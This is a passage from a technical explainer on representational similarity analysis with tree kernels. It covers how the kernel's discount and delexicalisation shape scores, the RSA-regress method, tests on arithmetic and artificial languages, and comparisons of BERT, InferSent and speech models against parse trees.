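The normalised kernel is 1 for identical trees and 0 for trees with no fragments in common. It is the cosine similarity of the two trees' lists of fragment counts, so when Chrupała and Alishahi use cosine for the activation vectors, they are using the same kind of measure for activations and trees. They subtract the kernel from 1 to get a dissimilarity. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025), which uses a tree kernel to measure how far one sentence influences the structure of the next, instead takes √(2 − 2K′), the Euclidean distance between the two lists after scaling both to length 1. Both formulas rank pairs of trees in the same order, so the choice between them can't affect a Spearman correlation, though it can affect a Pearson correlation.

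A full RSA needs this calculation for every pair of sentences. The 2,002 English sentences in Chrupała and Alishahi's study make 2,003,001 pairs, and a simple program would examine every pair of nodes in each. Moschitti's *Making Tree Kernels Practical for Natural Language Learning* (2006) presents a faster algorithm. It sorts the rules of each tree once, goes through two sorted lists side by side, and calculates C only for nodes that have the same rule. Trees *a* and *b* have 6 × 9 = 54 pairs of nodes, but only 8 have matching rules. In Moschitti's tests, the average running time grew in proportion to the size of the trees rather than to the square of their size. Training one classifier on his full data took 6 hours, compared with more than a week for the older method. Removing the words from the trees reduces the speedup, because every noun then matches every other noun.

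### Why large fragments get a discount

A similarity of 0.39 seems low for two sentences with the same kind of subject and the same division into subject and predicate. The table shows that 15 of the 24 fragments in tree *a* start at the S node, and 10 of those 15 include the rule VP → V. Tree *b* lacks that rule, so this one difference keeps all 10 from matching and lowers the score.

The effect gets worse as sentences get longer. If every phrase in a twenty-word sentence consists of a word followed by another phrase, down to a last phrase of two words, the tree has 3 × 2¹⁹ − 2 fragments starting at the top node, or nearly 1.6 million. Most of them are large, and a large fragment matches only if every rule in it matches. Two ordinary sentences of that length will almost certainly differ in several rules, so they share mainly small fragments, which are a tiny part of the total. At λ = 1,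 most pairs of sentences therefore have a similarity close to 0. Collins and Duffy called such a kernel "peaked" because a tree's similarity to itself far exceeds its similarity to any other tree.

A peaked kernel is awkward for RSA because it can put nearly all the tree dissimilarities close to 1. A Pearson correlation then depends largely on the few pairs that stand out, which will often be very short sentences with the same tree.

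Setting λ below 1 reduces the weight of large fragments. Each rule in a fragment contributes one factor of λ, so a fragment with *s* rules has weight λˢ. At λ = 0.5, a single rule has weight 1/2, and the complete tree *a*, which has six rules, has weight 1/64. Repeating the calculation gives K(a, b) = 5.81, K(a, a) = 5.23 and K(b, b) = 13.35, and the normalised similarity rises from 0.39 to 0.70.

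The discount also changes what the kernel measures. Trees *a* and *b* have 8 matches between single rules, which make up 44% of K(a, b) at λ = 1 and 69% at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches 0, only these matches count, and the similarity approaches 0.84. The kernel then compares how often each rule occurs in the two sentences and disregards how the rules fit together. A high λ makes the comparison so strict that most pairs look equally unlike. Lowering it separates the pairs better, but a network could then match much of the similarity structure by tracking how many nouns, determiners and simple noun phrases a sentence contains.

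Linguistic theory doesn't provide a correct value for the discount. Moschitti found that 0.4 gave the best accuracy for this kind of kernel, but his task was to label the roles that phrases play in relation to a verb. Chrupała and Alishahi reported results for both 1 and 0.5, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the discount.

### Removing the words

The kernel as Collins and Duffy defined it includes the words, since it treats the rule that puts *guest* under a noun node like any other rule. This would be a serious flaw for RSA, because networks represent sentences with the same words similarly. If the tree measure also scored sentences as more similar for sharing words, the network's similarity scores would correlate with the tree scores even if the network had learned no grammar.

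In the example, two shared words outweigh an identical structure. With the words left in and λ = 1, *The guest left* has a similarity of 0.27 to *The guest ordered a meal*, but only 0.25 to *A plane landed*, which has exactly the same structure.

Chrupała and Alishahi therefore delexicalised the trees of their English sentences, replacing every word with the placeholder X. The similarity between *The guest left* and *A plane landed* then rises to 1, and the similarity of each to the longer sentence is the 0.39 calculated above.

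A delexicalised tree keeps the labels directly above the words, so it still shows the order of the parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. A network that encodes parts of speech but no phrases could therefore agree with the kernel to some extent. Delexicalising also removes some information that a linguist might count as grammatical. *The guest ordered a meal* and *The guest ordered no meal* have the same delexicalised tree, because *a* and *no* are both determiners.

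### What the kernel treats as alike

The kernel gives no partial credit for similar rules. Suppose the longer sentence becomes *The guest ordered a good meal*, and the treebank analyses *a good meal* with the flat rule NP → D A N, where A is an adjective. The kernel counts no overlap between that rule and NP → D N. At λ = 1 the similarity between the versions with and without *good* is only 0.31, lower than the 0.39 between *The guest left* and *The guest ordered a meal*. Few readers would agree that adding one adjective changes a sentence more than adding an object. At λ = 0.5 the two similarities are 0.71 and 0.70, so the discount removes the worst of the problem. Treebanks with flat trees, such as the Penn Treebank with its thousands of verb-phrase rules, will produce many similar rules that don't match.

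A fragment's position in the sentence does not directly affect the similarity. In the worked example, the subject of *The guest left* matched the object *a meal* just as well as it matched the subject *the guest*. Removing the words also removes the information about who does what to whom, so *The guest thanked the host* and *The host thanked the guest* have a similarity of 1. This is reasonable for a measure of syntactic form, but it lowers the agreement with the trees for a network that represents these two sentences differently, as a good model of meaning should.

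The similarity also depends on which fragments are counted. Moschitti distinguished the fragments described here, which can stop at any label, from complete subtrees, which must continue down to the words. Counting only complete subtrees would put the similarity of *a* and *b* at 0.74 without any discount, because the trees would have far fewer large parts that could differ. Moschitti got better accuracy with the larger set of fragments in his labelling task, which is some reason to think the extra fragments carry useful information, though again for a different purpose.

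### Other ways to compare structures

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of steps that turns one tree into another, where a step inserts, deletes or relabels a node. If the placeholders are left out, *The guest left* is three steps from *The guest ordered a meal* (add an NP, a D and an N), and adding *good* takes one more. Edit distance therefore orders the adjective example more intuitively, but its weakness is that the distance between two trees is always at least the difference in their number of nodes, so sentences of very different lengths can never be close.

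In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations…*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences and used RSA to compare the brain activity with many models of the sentences, including constituency trees. They compared the trees by edit distance and by a measure of shared subtrees. The edit-distance scores strongly reflected sentence length, and the tree-based models matched the brain activity poorly. The trees also did not distinguish sentences in which nouns had swapped roles, such as *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director* and *The director brought the cameraman to the equipment*.

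The kernel needs some adjustment for dependency trees, because their nodes are words and their links don't correspond to the phrase rules of a grammar. Moschitti (2006), in *Efficient Convolution Kernels for Dependency and Constituent Syntactic Trees*, proposed a partial tree kernel for them, in which a fragment may include only some of a node's children. If one word has an extra modifier, the rest of its dependents can then still match those of another word.

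Coco, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production…*, used a dependency-tree kernel in an analysis closely related to RSA. They recorded the eye movements of English, Portuguese and Japanese speakers describing pictures, and asked whether people who produced similar sentences had also looked around the pictures in similar ways. They removed words and part-of-speech labels from the trees and required matching parts to be in the same order, so a subject–verb–object sentence did not match an object–verb–subject one. They then fitted a regression to about 2.8 million pairs, with similarity of meaning as another predictor, rather than correlating two matrices. Syntactic similarity was almost unrelated to similarity of meaning (the correlation within languages was 0.019), so the regression could separate their effects. Meaning had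 a broader influence than syntax, whose effect was limited to descriptions of the same scene in the same language, while the speaker was still planning.

An analyst can also convert each tree into numbers and use an ordinary distance. *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension* represents each of 120 spoken sentences as a list of word depths, which a probe estimates from BERT as the sentence unfolds. It computes the cosine distance between each pair of lists, then uses RSA to compare the resulting matrix with recordings of listeners' brain activity. This method is simpler than a kernel, but word depths alone do not determine which words form a phrase.

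Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a common choice for representing meaning, draws the events in a sentence and their participants as a graph. The usual measure for comparing two such graphs, SMATCH, counts the labelled connections they share. *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles* (2020) points out that SMATCH and the other measures then in use gave no credit for similar concepts, so replacing *meal* with *dinner* would lower the score as much as replacing it with *airport*. It proposes a variant that measures how similar the concepts are.

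Chrupała and Alishahi planned to extend their work to dependency trees and AMR graphs. Fodor and colleagues compared the same AMR graphs once with SMATCH and once with WWLK, a measure that first turns each node into a vector based on its connections. The graphs' correlation with brain activity was relatively high under SMATCH and low under WWLK. Fodor and colleagues could only speculate about the reason, but nothing except the similarity measure had changed. An RSA score against a linguistic structure therefore depends on how the structures are compared as well as on the structure itself.

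### RSA-regress

Plain RSA can give a low score for information that a network does encode. Chrupała and Alishahi give the example of sentence length, which may be easy to predict from the activations but have little influence on their overall geometry, because the network encodes so much else about the sentences. They introduced RSA-regress to measure how well one set of similarities predicts another.

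1. Choose a set of anchor sentences R₁, …, R_m and keep them fixed. Chrupała and Alishahi used 200 anchors, separate from the sentences under study.
2. For each sentence X_i, calculate the similarity of its activation vector to the activation vector of every anchor. This gives a list **u**_i of *m* numbers, one per anchor.
3. Calculate the similarity of the sentence's tree to the tree of every anchor, which gives a second list **v**_i of the same length.
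4. Fit a linear regression that predicts **v**_i from **u**_i.
5. Test the regression on sentences it was not fitted to, and report the correlation between the predicted and the actual tree similarities.

Suppose the two anchors are *The guest left* and *The guest ordered a meal*, with λ = 1. The tree of *A plane landed* has similarities (1.00, 0.39) to the anchors, and the tree of *The guest ordered a good meal* has (0.25, 0.31). The network's cosine similarities might be (0.6, 0.5) for the first sentence and (0.7, 0.9) for the second. The regression fits weights to convert the network's pairs into the tree pairs across all the sentences. It predicts each tree similarity from both network similarities, so the network's similarity to the second anchor can help predict the tree's similarity to the first.

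In symbols, the regression looks for a matrix of weights **B** and a list of constants **c** that minimise

Σ_i ‖**B u**_i + **c** − **v**_i‖² + α‖**B**‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, which discourages the regression from fitting noise in the sample. Chrupała and Alishahi tried six values of α, from 0.001 to 100, using tenfold cross-validation for each. They split the sentences into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine and predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They reported the correlation for the best α. Choosing α by the reported score biases that score upward, though probably only slightly with six candidates and about 2,000 sentences.

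Unlike plain RSA, RSA-regress has trained parameters. With 200 anchors on each side, **B** contains 40,000 weights and **c** another 200 constants, all fitted to trees from the treebank. This makes the method resemble a probe, although its inputs are similarities. Its score also means something different from an RSA score. If a network places sentences with similar trees far apart, plain RSA gives a negative correlation, but the regression can still predict well by using negative weights. Chrupała and Alishahi therefore recommend reporting both scores. Their public toolkit, *URSA*, implements both methods.

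*Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) later applied RSA-regress to models that process recorded speech. It kept the delexicalised trees, the 200 anchors and λ = 0.5. The recordings had no hand-annotated trees, so the trees came from an automatic parser, whose mistakes become part of the regression's target. The paper plots R², the share of variance explained, whereas Chrupała and Alishahi reported a correlation, so readers need to convert one before comparing the two studies. When the predictions are well calibrated, R² is roughly the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an R² of about 0.5.

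## Tests on artificial languages whose structure is known

Nobody knows in advance how much syntax a language model encodes, so researchers can't check its RSA score against a known answer. A low score could mean that the model lacks syntax, or that the method is insensitive to the syntax it has. Testing the method on a system that researchers already understand helps distinguish these possibilities.

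Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed that a reasonable method can do badly when tested on a system whose structure is known. They applied standard techniques from neuroscience to a simulation of the processor used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. In one experiment they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though the transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders and are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should check their methods on complex man-made systems before relying on them for brains.

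### An arithmetic language

In studies of language, the man-made system can be an artificial language. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks on arithmetic expressions containing whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus and brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so each expression has only one tree, and its meaning is its value. They chose this language to study how meaning builds up through nested structure without ambiguity, irregular forms or idioms.

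Chrupała and Alishahi tested RSA on a similar language, with single digits and arithmetic modulo 10, so 3+7 gives 0 and every expression has a value from 0 to 9. They wanted a language whose syntax and semantics they understood fully and which a network could learn completely. They trained three LSTM encoders with the same architecture, each on a different task. The correct outputs for the expression (6−(2+3)) are as follows.

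- **Value:** 1.
- **Depth:** 2, the number of levels of nesting.
- **Prefix form:** (−6(+23)), in which each operator comes before the two parts it combines.

A fourth encoder kept its random weights as an untrained control.

The depth of a fully bracketed expression is the largest number of brackets open at once, so a network can find it by counting. The expression's value depends on its whole structure, but a network can compute it without building the tree. In (8−((5−7)−2)), the obvious method is to work out the inner brackets first, which gives 5−7 = −2, then −2−2 = −4, then 8−(−4) = 12. A network could also keep a running total, going from 8 to 3, 10 and 12 as it reads the numbers. It would have to keep track of which signs apply inside the open brackets, but it wouldn't need to store a separate result for each bracket. Hupkes and colleagues found that their networks followed a strategy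 close to the running total.

Producing the prefix form requires more information about the tree, because the network has to identify each operator's two operands. If RSA with a tree kernel works, the prefix encoder should score high on it, and much higher than the untrained control. The value encoder should score high when its representations are compared with expression values.

Chrupała and Alishahi ran the analysis on 2,000 test expressions, with 200 others as anchors for RSA-regress. They measured the dissimilarity of two expressions as the absolute difference between their values or depths. The table gives the main scores, which are all correlations.

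| Compared with the activations | Method | Encoder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Probe | Value | 0.97 |
| Value | RSA | Value | 0.62 |
| Depth | Probe | Untrained | 0.80 |
| Trees (kernel, λ = 0.5) | RSA | Untrained | −0.33 |
| Trees (kernel, λ = 0.5) | RSA | Prefix | 0.53 |
| Trees (kernel, λ = 0.5) | RSA-regress | Untrained | 0.63 |
| Trees (kernel, λ = 0.5) | RSA-regress | Prefix | 0.96 |

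Both RSA methods passed the basic test, since the prefix encoder scored far higher against the trees than the untrained encoder did. But the scores need careful interpretation even in this simple setting.

The value encoder, for instance, clearly encodes the value, since a probe recovers it almost perfectly, but RSA gives only 0.62 for the same activations. Part of the reason is probably that the vectors also differ in ways unrelated to the value, and RSA counts all those differences. The dissimilarity chosen for the values may matter too. In arithmetic modulo 10, 9 and 0 are neighbours because 9+1 = 0, yet their absolute difference is the largest possible. If a network arranged the ten values evenly around a circle and encoded nothing else, it would distinguish every value perfectly, but its RSA score would be only 0.63 with all values equally common. The value encoder can't have used only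 such a circle, since a linear probe would then have reached only 0.80. Still, the example shows that a poor choice of dissimilarity can produce a low RSA score even when the researcher knows exactly what the expressions mean.

### Why the untrained score was negative

An untrained network's RSA score need not be zero, but a clearly negative one such as −0.33 is surprising. Chrupała and Alishahi's scatterplot shows that, for the untrained encoder, pairs of expressions with more similar trees tend to have less similar activations.

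Expression length could well explain the negative correlation, which doesn't mean that the network represents syntax in reverse. An untrained LSTM's final state depends mostly on the last few symbols, and long expressions often end in a run of closing brackets, so their vectors may be very similar. Their trees can still differ considerably, and the kernel gives large trees a low similarity unless they match in many places. Pairs of long expressions would then have similar activations but dissimilar trees, which lowers the correlation. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the direction of the effect could be different for another architecture or set of expressions.

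Since the starting point can be well away from zero, Chrupała and Alishahi recommend reporting the difference between the trained and untrained RSA scores. For the prefix encoder this is 0.53 − (−0.33) = 0.86. The subtraction makes sense because RSA has no parameters to fit. Both scores come from the same fixed calculation on the same expressions, so the difference comes from what training did to the activations. (It is no longer a correlation, though, and could in principle be as high as 2.)

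### Why subtraction is misleading for a regression

The corresponding difference for RSA-regress is 0.96 − 0.63 = 0.33, about a third of the trained prefix encoder's score. This may not measure how much training contributed, because the regression might use different information in each network. It might reach 0.63 on the untrained network through length and closing brackets, and 0.96 on the trained one through a proper record of which parts belong together.

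The probe for depth has the same problem. The untrained network already scores 0.80, so even an encoder that represented depth perfectly could lead by no more than 0.20. The scale also makes high scores look closer together than they are. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. By that measure, the untrained network leaves about 60% of the variation in tree similarities unexplained in RSA-regress and the prefix encoder leaves about 8%, but subtracting one score from the other hides most of this improvement.

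A simple alternative is to report both scores. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) did this in *Analyzing analytical methods*, a study of whether three networks that process recorded speech encode phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. For the two recurrent networks, a classifier given the activations at a single moment identified phonemes nearly as well when the network was untrained as when it was trained. Even with random weights, a recurrent layer mixes in information from preceding moments, which probably helped the classifier. With that method alone, Chrupała and colleagues would have concluded that learning had little effect on how these networks encode phonemes.

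The result changed when Chrupała and colleagues pooled the activations over each whole utterance. Both probes and RSA then clearly separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. RSA on single moments gave low correlations for both kinds of network, possibly because the target was only whether two moments had the same phoneme. A yes-or-no variable with few "yes" cases limits how high a correlation can go. Chrupała and colleagues recommended always running the untrained network and using more than one method.

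Another option is to give the untrained network's dissimilarity matrix its own place in a regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) does this in comparing a GPT model with brain activity during language learning. One of its analyses predicts the brain matrix from three matrices that describe how the model's representations changed at successive stages of training. For each pair of items, the regression has the form

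D_brain = b₀ + b₁D_stage 1 + b₂D_stage 2 + b₃D_stage 3 + c₁D_untrained + c₂D_length + c₃D_block + error.

The last three matrices are controls for the untrained model, the length of the stimuli and the block of the experiment in which they appeared. The regression credits a training stage only for agreement with the brain that the other matrices can't explain. This avoids subtracting scores but can be too strict. If training strengthens a pattern already present in the untrained network, the regression may attribute much of the agreement to the control.

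### A geometry that appears and then fades

Comparing an untrained network with a fully trained one also leaves out what happens during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) used RSA to follow small Transformers through training on three artificial languages. They found that some structure appeared and largely faded before training ended.

They were interested in an apparent conflict between the theory of neural collapse and what language models represent. When a network learns to sort items into equally common classes and trains for long enough, its last-layer vectors tend towards a pattern in which all members of a class get the same vector and all classes are equally far apart. An image classifier that has collapsed places cars as far from trucks as from dogs. Predicting the next word is also a kind of classification, so if a language model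 collapsed, its vectors would reflect only the next word and lose any other similarity between contexts. Yet language models do represent such similarities, for instance that *Mary broke the* is likely to be followed by something rigid and inanimate.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, traced this kind of structure to patterns in which words follow which contexts. Two contexts that share several possible next words end up with similar vectors. But a long context rarely occurs twice in the training data, so it usually appears with only one next word. *Structure Before Collapse* examines whether similar contexts can still get similar vectors when their labels don't connect them in this way.

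The first language describes coloured shapes. Each input consists of an identification number, a variety of colour and a variety of shape. For example, the correct output for *768 dark_red small_circle* is *red_circle*. There are eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. The network receives no explicit information that *red_circle* and *red_square* have anything in common. Every example has a different identification number, so no input occurs with two labels.

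The second language has a fixed word order, with a subject, a verb and some optional adjectives, and the network has to predict the object. The object's class depends on the classes of both the subject and the verb. In the third language, the final token belongs to the same class as the closest earlier token that c-commands it. Roughly, one node in a syntax tree c-commands another if the node directly above the first also contains the second. The network therefore has to use the tree, which is marked by brackets in the input, to identify the right earlier token.

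| Language | Examples | Labels | Layers | Length of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 800 | 8 | 1–8 | 4–64 |
| Fixed word order | 10,000 | 100 | 2–6 | 32–256 |
| Nested structure | 2,000 | 16 | 4–8 | 8–256 |

Zhao and colleagues compared each network's last-layer vectors with two hypothesis matrices, which contain similarities rather than dissimilarities. Each entry in the semantic matrix is the number of hidden classes that two inputs share. In the first language, two red circles have a similarity of 2, a red circle and a red square 1, and a red circle and a blue square 0. In the label matrix, pairs of inputs with the same label have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, as neural collapse predicts. For the second language, where some verb classes are much more common than others, they used a version of the label matrix that allows for unequal frequencies.

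The correlation with the semantic matrix rose early in training and then fell, while the correlation with the label matrix grew later. In the first two languages, the semantic pattern was clear after 30 of the 10,000 passes through the training data. For some networks trained on colours and shapes, the correlation with the semantic matrix came close to 1, so the hidden classes accounted for nearly all of the geometry. Larger networks generally showed a stronger semantic phase and a stronger shift towards the labels. This rules out the simplest explanation, that networks group similar inputs only because they lack the capacity to keep them apart.

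However, the two hypothesis matrices overlap, because inputs with the same label also share all their hidden classes. In the first language, the matrices correlate at about 0.71 when the eight labels are equally common. A completely collapsed network would therefore still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the semantic matrix, even though its representations would have lost all trace of what red circles and red squares have in common. To address this, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Under neural collapse, all such pairs are equally similar, so collapse can't explain any remaining agreement with the semantic matrix. The correlation again rose early and declined later, which makes the finding much more convincing.

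Networks trained on the nested language went through the same changes more slowly. The semantic correlation peaked later, and faint semantic groups remained at the end of training. Networks with vectors of only 8 or 16 numbers kept more of the semantic pattern than wider ones. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the hierarchical structure might be harder to learn and might favour the coarser grouping, but they left this for future work. The label pattern was generally strongest near the output. In the first language, semantic structure could persist in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last one.

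### Where the early structure comes from

Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the input tokens, scales the sum to length 1 and predicts the label from it. The model has no attention and ignores word order, so neither attention nor multiple layers can be necessary for the effect.

In this model it is possible to calculate what the first training step does. Let **B** be a table with a row for each attribute (red, blue, circle and so on) and a column for each label, containing 1 where the label has the attribute and 0 elsewhere. The entry of **BᵀB** for two labels is then the number of attributes they share, which is exactly what the semantic matrix contains. If each label has *m* examples, and the network starts with no strong preference among the labels, the first step changes the vectors by approximately

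αη **W**(**I** + m**BᵀB**),

with one column for each label. Here η is the learning rate, α depends on the initial length of the vectors, and **W** is a fixed matrix that turns vectors into predictions. The identity matrix **I** comes from the identification numbers, which are unique to each example. The other term comes from the attributes. Adjusting the vector for *red* moves every red example at once, so these adjustments add up across examples, whereas an adjustment to one identification number affects a single example. With many examples per label, the shared attributes dominate the first step.

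They also proved that the label pattern replaces the semantic structure if training reaches the best possible solution. This proof relies on scaling the vectors to length 1. Without the scaling, the model keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training. Both results assume that the prediction matrix **W** is fixed, but simulations that also trained **W** showed the same two phases.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to full-sized language models. The toy networks were trained on the same examples 10,000 times, while a language model is usually trained on most of its text only once and may never get near collapse. The toy networks also made only one prediction per example, whereas a language model predicts a word at every position, including the first few, where the context is short and common enough to be followed by many different words.

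### From artificial languages to natural ones

The arithmetic experiment shows that RSA with a tree kernel can detect tree structure when a network has been trained to use it. It also suggests that a good score can be modest. The prefix encoder's only task was about structure, yet it scored just 0.53 with plain RSA. A language model also has to represent topic, meaning and style, so it could easily score lower even if it encoded syntax thoroughly.

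Natural sentences are also a harder test than the arithmetic expressions, which had brackets around every operation. A reader of English has to work out the grouping, and sometimes more than one is possible. Researchers can also know the structure of a language without knowing how a network processes it. Hupkes and colleagues had to run further experiments to find out that their networks kept something like a running total. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a stricter kind of test, in which researchers compile a simple program into a network's weights, so they know the network's procedure as well as the structure of its input.

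The third language in *Structure Before Collapse* is closer to real grammar, but its semantic matrix compares classes of tokens, not trees. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used only one part of speech so that the network had no other categories to learn. They note that if the network had to learn parts of speech and meanings together, there would no longer be a single correct similarity matrix to compare it with. Everyone who analyzes natural language this way has the same problem.

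## Trained models compared with the parse trees of real sentences

After testing tree-kernel RSA on the arithmetic language, Chrupała and Alishahi applied it to English, in the first such comparison between trained sentence encoders and a treebank. They used 2,002 sentences from the English Web Treebank, which make about two million pairs, and another 200 as anchors for RSA-regress. They scored each pair of delexicalised constituency trees with the tree kernel, at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and compared these scores with the similarities between the same sentences' representations in each of three encoders.

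The simplest encoder, a bag of words, served as a baseline. It lists how often each word occurs in a sentence, ignores word order and involves no learning. InferSent, from 2017, is an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and combines its states by max pooling. It was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For BERT, Chrupała and Alishahi used the 24-layer version and took the CLS vector at each layer to represent the sentence. They also ran InferSent and BERT with random weights and random word vectors. The scores below are correlations, and the models are now dated.

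| Encoder | RSA, λ = 0.5 | RSA, λ = 1 | RSA-regress, λ = 0.5 | RSA-regress, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| InferSent, untrained | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| InferSent, trained | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT last layer, untrained | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| BERT last layer, trained | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| BERT best layer, untrained | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
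| BERT best layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The best layer is the one with the highest score in that column, so it may be a different layer each time.

### How much training added

At λ = 0.5 every encoder correlates with the trees, including those that can't have learned any grammar. A bag of words has a correlation of 0.18, probably in part because function words indicate some of the structure. Two sentences that both contain *the* and *of* both have a determiner and a preposition, so their trees share some fragments even without the words.

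At λ = 1, where large fragments count in full, the baselines drop to about zero or below and only the trained networks stay clearly positive. This is the best evidence in the table that the networks learned something about sentence structure from training. The correlations are still small. BERT's is 0.18, so the trees account for about 3% of the variance in its similarities. But even the arithmetic encoder trained to produce prefix forms reached only 0.35 at the same λ, so 0.18 is not negligible for a language model.

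A rank correlation would have been less sensitive to the few pairs that stand out under the strict kernel, but the paper reports only Pearson's correlation.

InferSent and BERT have similar scores at λ = 0.5 (0.30 and 0.32), but BERT's best layer gained 0.18 over its untrained version, while InferSent gained 0.06. Chrupała and Alishahi recommend this comparison with untrained models for plain RSA. InferSent's gain may not come from its sentence encoder, because the trained version starts from fastText word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, while the untrained version starts from random ones. Word vectors carry information about parts of speech, so they could account for much of the 0.06. Averaging the same fastText vectors would have made a useful extra baseline.

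InferSent's RSA-regress score rose from 0.51 to 0.71 with training, or from roughly 26% to 50% of the variance explained. Training seems to have made the trees much more predictable from InferSent's vectors while hardly changing how well the overall geometry matched them. The regression may have used different information in the trained and untrained versions, so the gain need not reflect grammatical knowledge.

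A later review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), describes the experiment's result more strongly than its numbers support. It says the experiment found a significant correspondence between the geometry of various language models and syntax trees, but only one of the two trained networks, BERT, is a language model. The original paper also gives no significance tests or margins of error, and it doesn't report whether other random initialisations would have produced similar scores without training.

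### The choice of vector and layer

BERT's good result depends on the choice of layer. Its last layer scores 0.16 at λ = 0.5, slightly less than a bag of words. Picking the highest of 24 scores biases the result upward, but probably not by much here, since Chrupała and Alishahi picked the best layer of the untrained network in the same way and got only 0.14. Choosing the layer on half of the sentences and scoring it on the other half would have removed the bias.

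The trained network's scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the method and on λ, and then declined. Chrupała and Alishahi described these as intermediate layers, though layer 22 of 24 is close to the output. They took the decline to mean that the final layers increasingly encode aspects of the sentence other than syntax.

The decline in the last layers may also come from using the CLS vector. BERT was trained both to fill in missing words and to judge from the final CLS vector whether one passage followed another in the original text. In the last layers, the CLS vector may have specialised in that judgement while the vectors of the ordinary words kept their grammatical information. Repeating the analysis with an average of the word vectors would show whether they decline too, but the paper reports results only for the CLS vector.

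Using the CLS vector also complicates the comparison with InferSent. Every sentence begins with the same CLS token in the same position, so its vector contains nothing about the sentence until the layers mix in information from the other words. InferSent's max pooling uses all the words directly. At λ = 0.5, untrained InferSent scored 0.24 and the last layer of untrained BERT scored 0.12, but this difference may be due as much to the choice of vector as to the design of the network.

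### Length and genre

Chrupała and Alishahi don't report any control for sentence length in the treebank experiment. Normalising the kernel corrects for the number of fragments in a tree, but short trees can still resemble each other more than they resemble long ones. Length can also affect the activation vectors. With max pooling, for example, the largest of thirty values will usually exceed the largest of five. Length could therefore explain part of untrained InferSent's score of 0.24.

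The untrained control removes the influence of length only if length affects the trained and untrained geometries equally, and nobody has shown that it does. The analysis could easily have included a matrix of length differences, or it could have compared only sentences with the same number of words.

Genre is another possible confound. The English Web Treebank mixes several kinds of online text, which differ in topic and grammar. Reviews probably contain many fragments like *Great food!* and *Friendly staff!*, which have the same structure and similar meanings. A network that groups reviews together because of their topic would then also match the trees to some extent, even with the words removed from the trees. A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for each genre.

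### The same method applied to speech

Spoken language is a harder case because word boundaries aren't marked in the input. In *Wave to Syntax*, Shen and colleagues looked for syntax in two kinds of speech model. Self-supervised models learn from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden stretches of the audio. Visually grounded models learn to match spoken descriptions with pictures. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and SpokenCOCO, a collection of photo captions read aloud.

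Shen and colleagues combined RSA-regress on delexicalised trees with a probe that predicted the depth of each sentence's tree. They compared the depth probe with a prediction from the number of words, but didn't run this control for the tree-kernel analysis, which used a bag-of-words baseline. A bag of words reflects length only indirectly, so sentence length may again explain part of the tree-kernel scores.

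Syntax was most prominent in the middle layers and clearer in models with more parameters. However, Shen and colleagues found in the bag-of-words comparison that syntactic and lexical information were highly correlated, so a speech model could appear to encode syntax merely because it had learned to recognise words.

Later studies confirm the middle-layer peak with other methods and help to explain it. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (2025) reports that self-supervised speech models peak in the middle layers and fall sharply in the final ones, while encoders trained for speech recognition stay level or improve. The drop therefore seems to depend on the training task. A model that predicts audio needs its last layers for acoustic detail, much as BERT may need its last CLS vectors to judge pairs of passages.

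Researchers have also studied speech models in other languages, though without tree kernels. *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024) uses linear probes on spontaneous French speech and names *Wave to Syntax* as the closest earlier study. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch speech. They used RSA to compare the models with acoustic features and with word meanings, but used a structural probe for syntax.

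A structural probe learns a linear transformation of a sentence's word vectors that makes the distances between them match the distances between the words in the dependency tree. In *I prefer a morning flight*, for example, *morning* and *flight* are one link apart and *I* and *a* are three links apart. Because the probe compares words within one sentence, rather than whole sentences as tree-kernel RSA does, it can produce a tree for each sentence. The usual score is the percentage of links the probe gets right.

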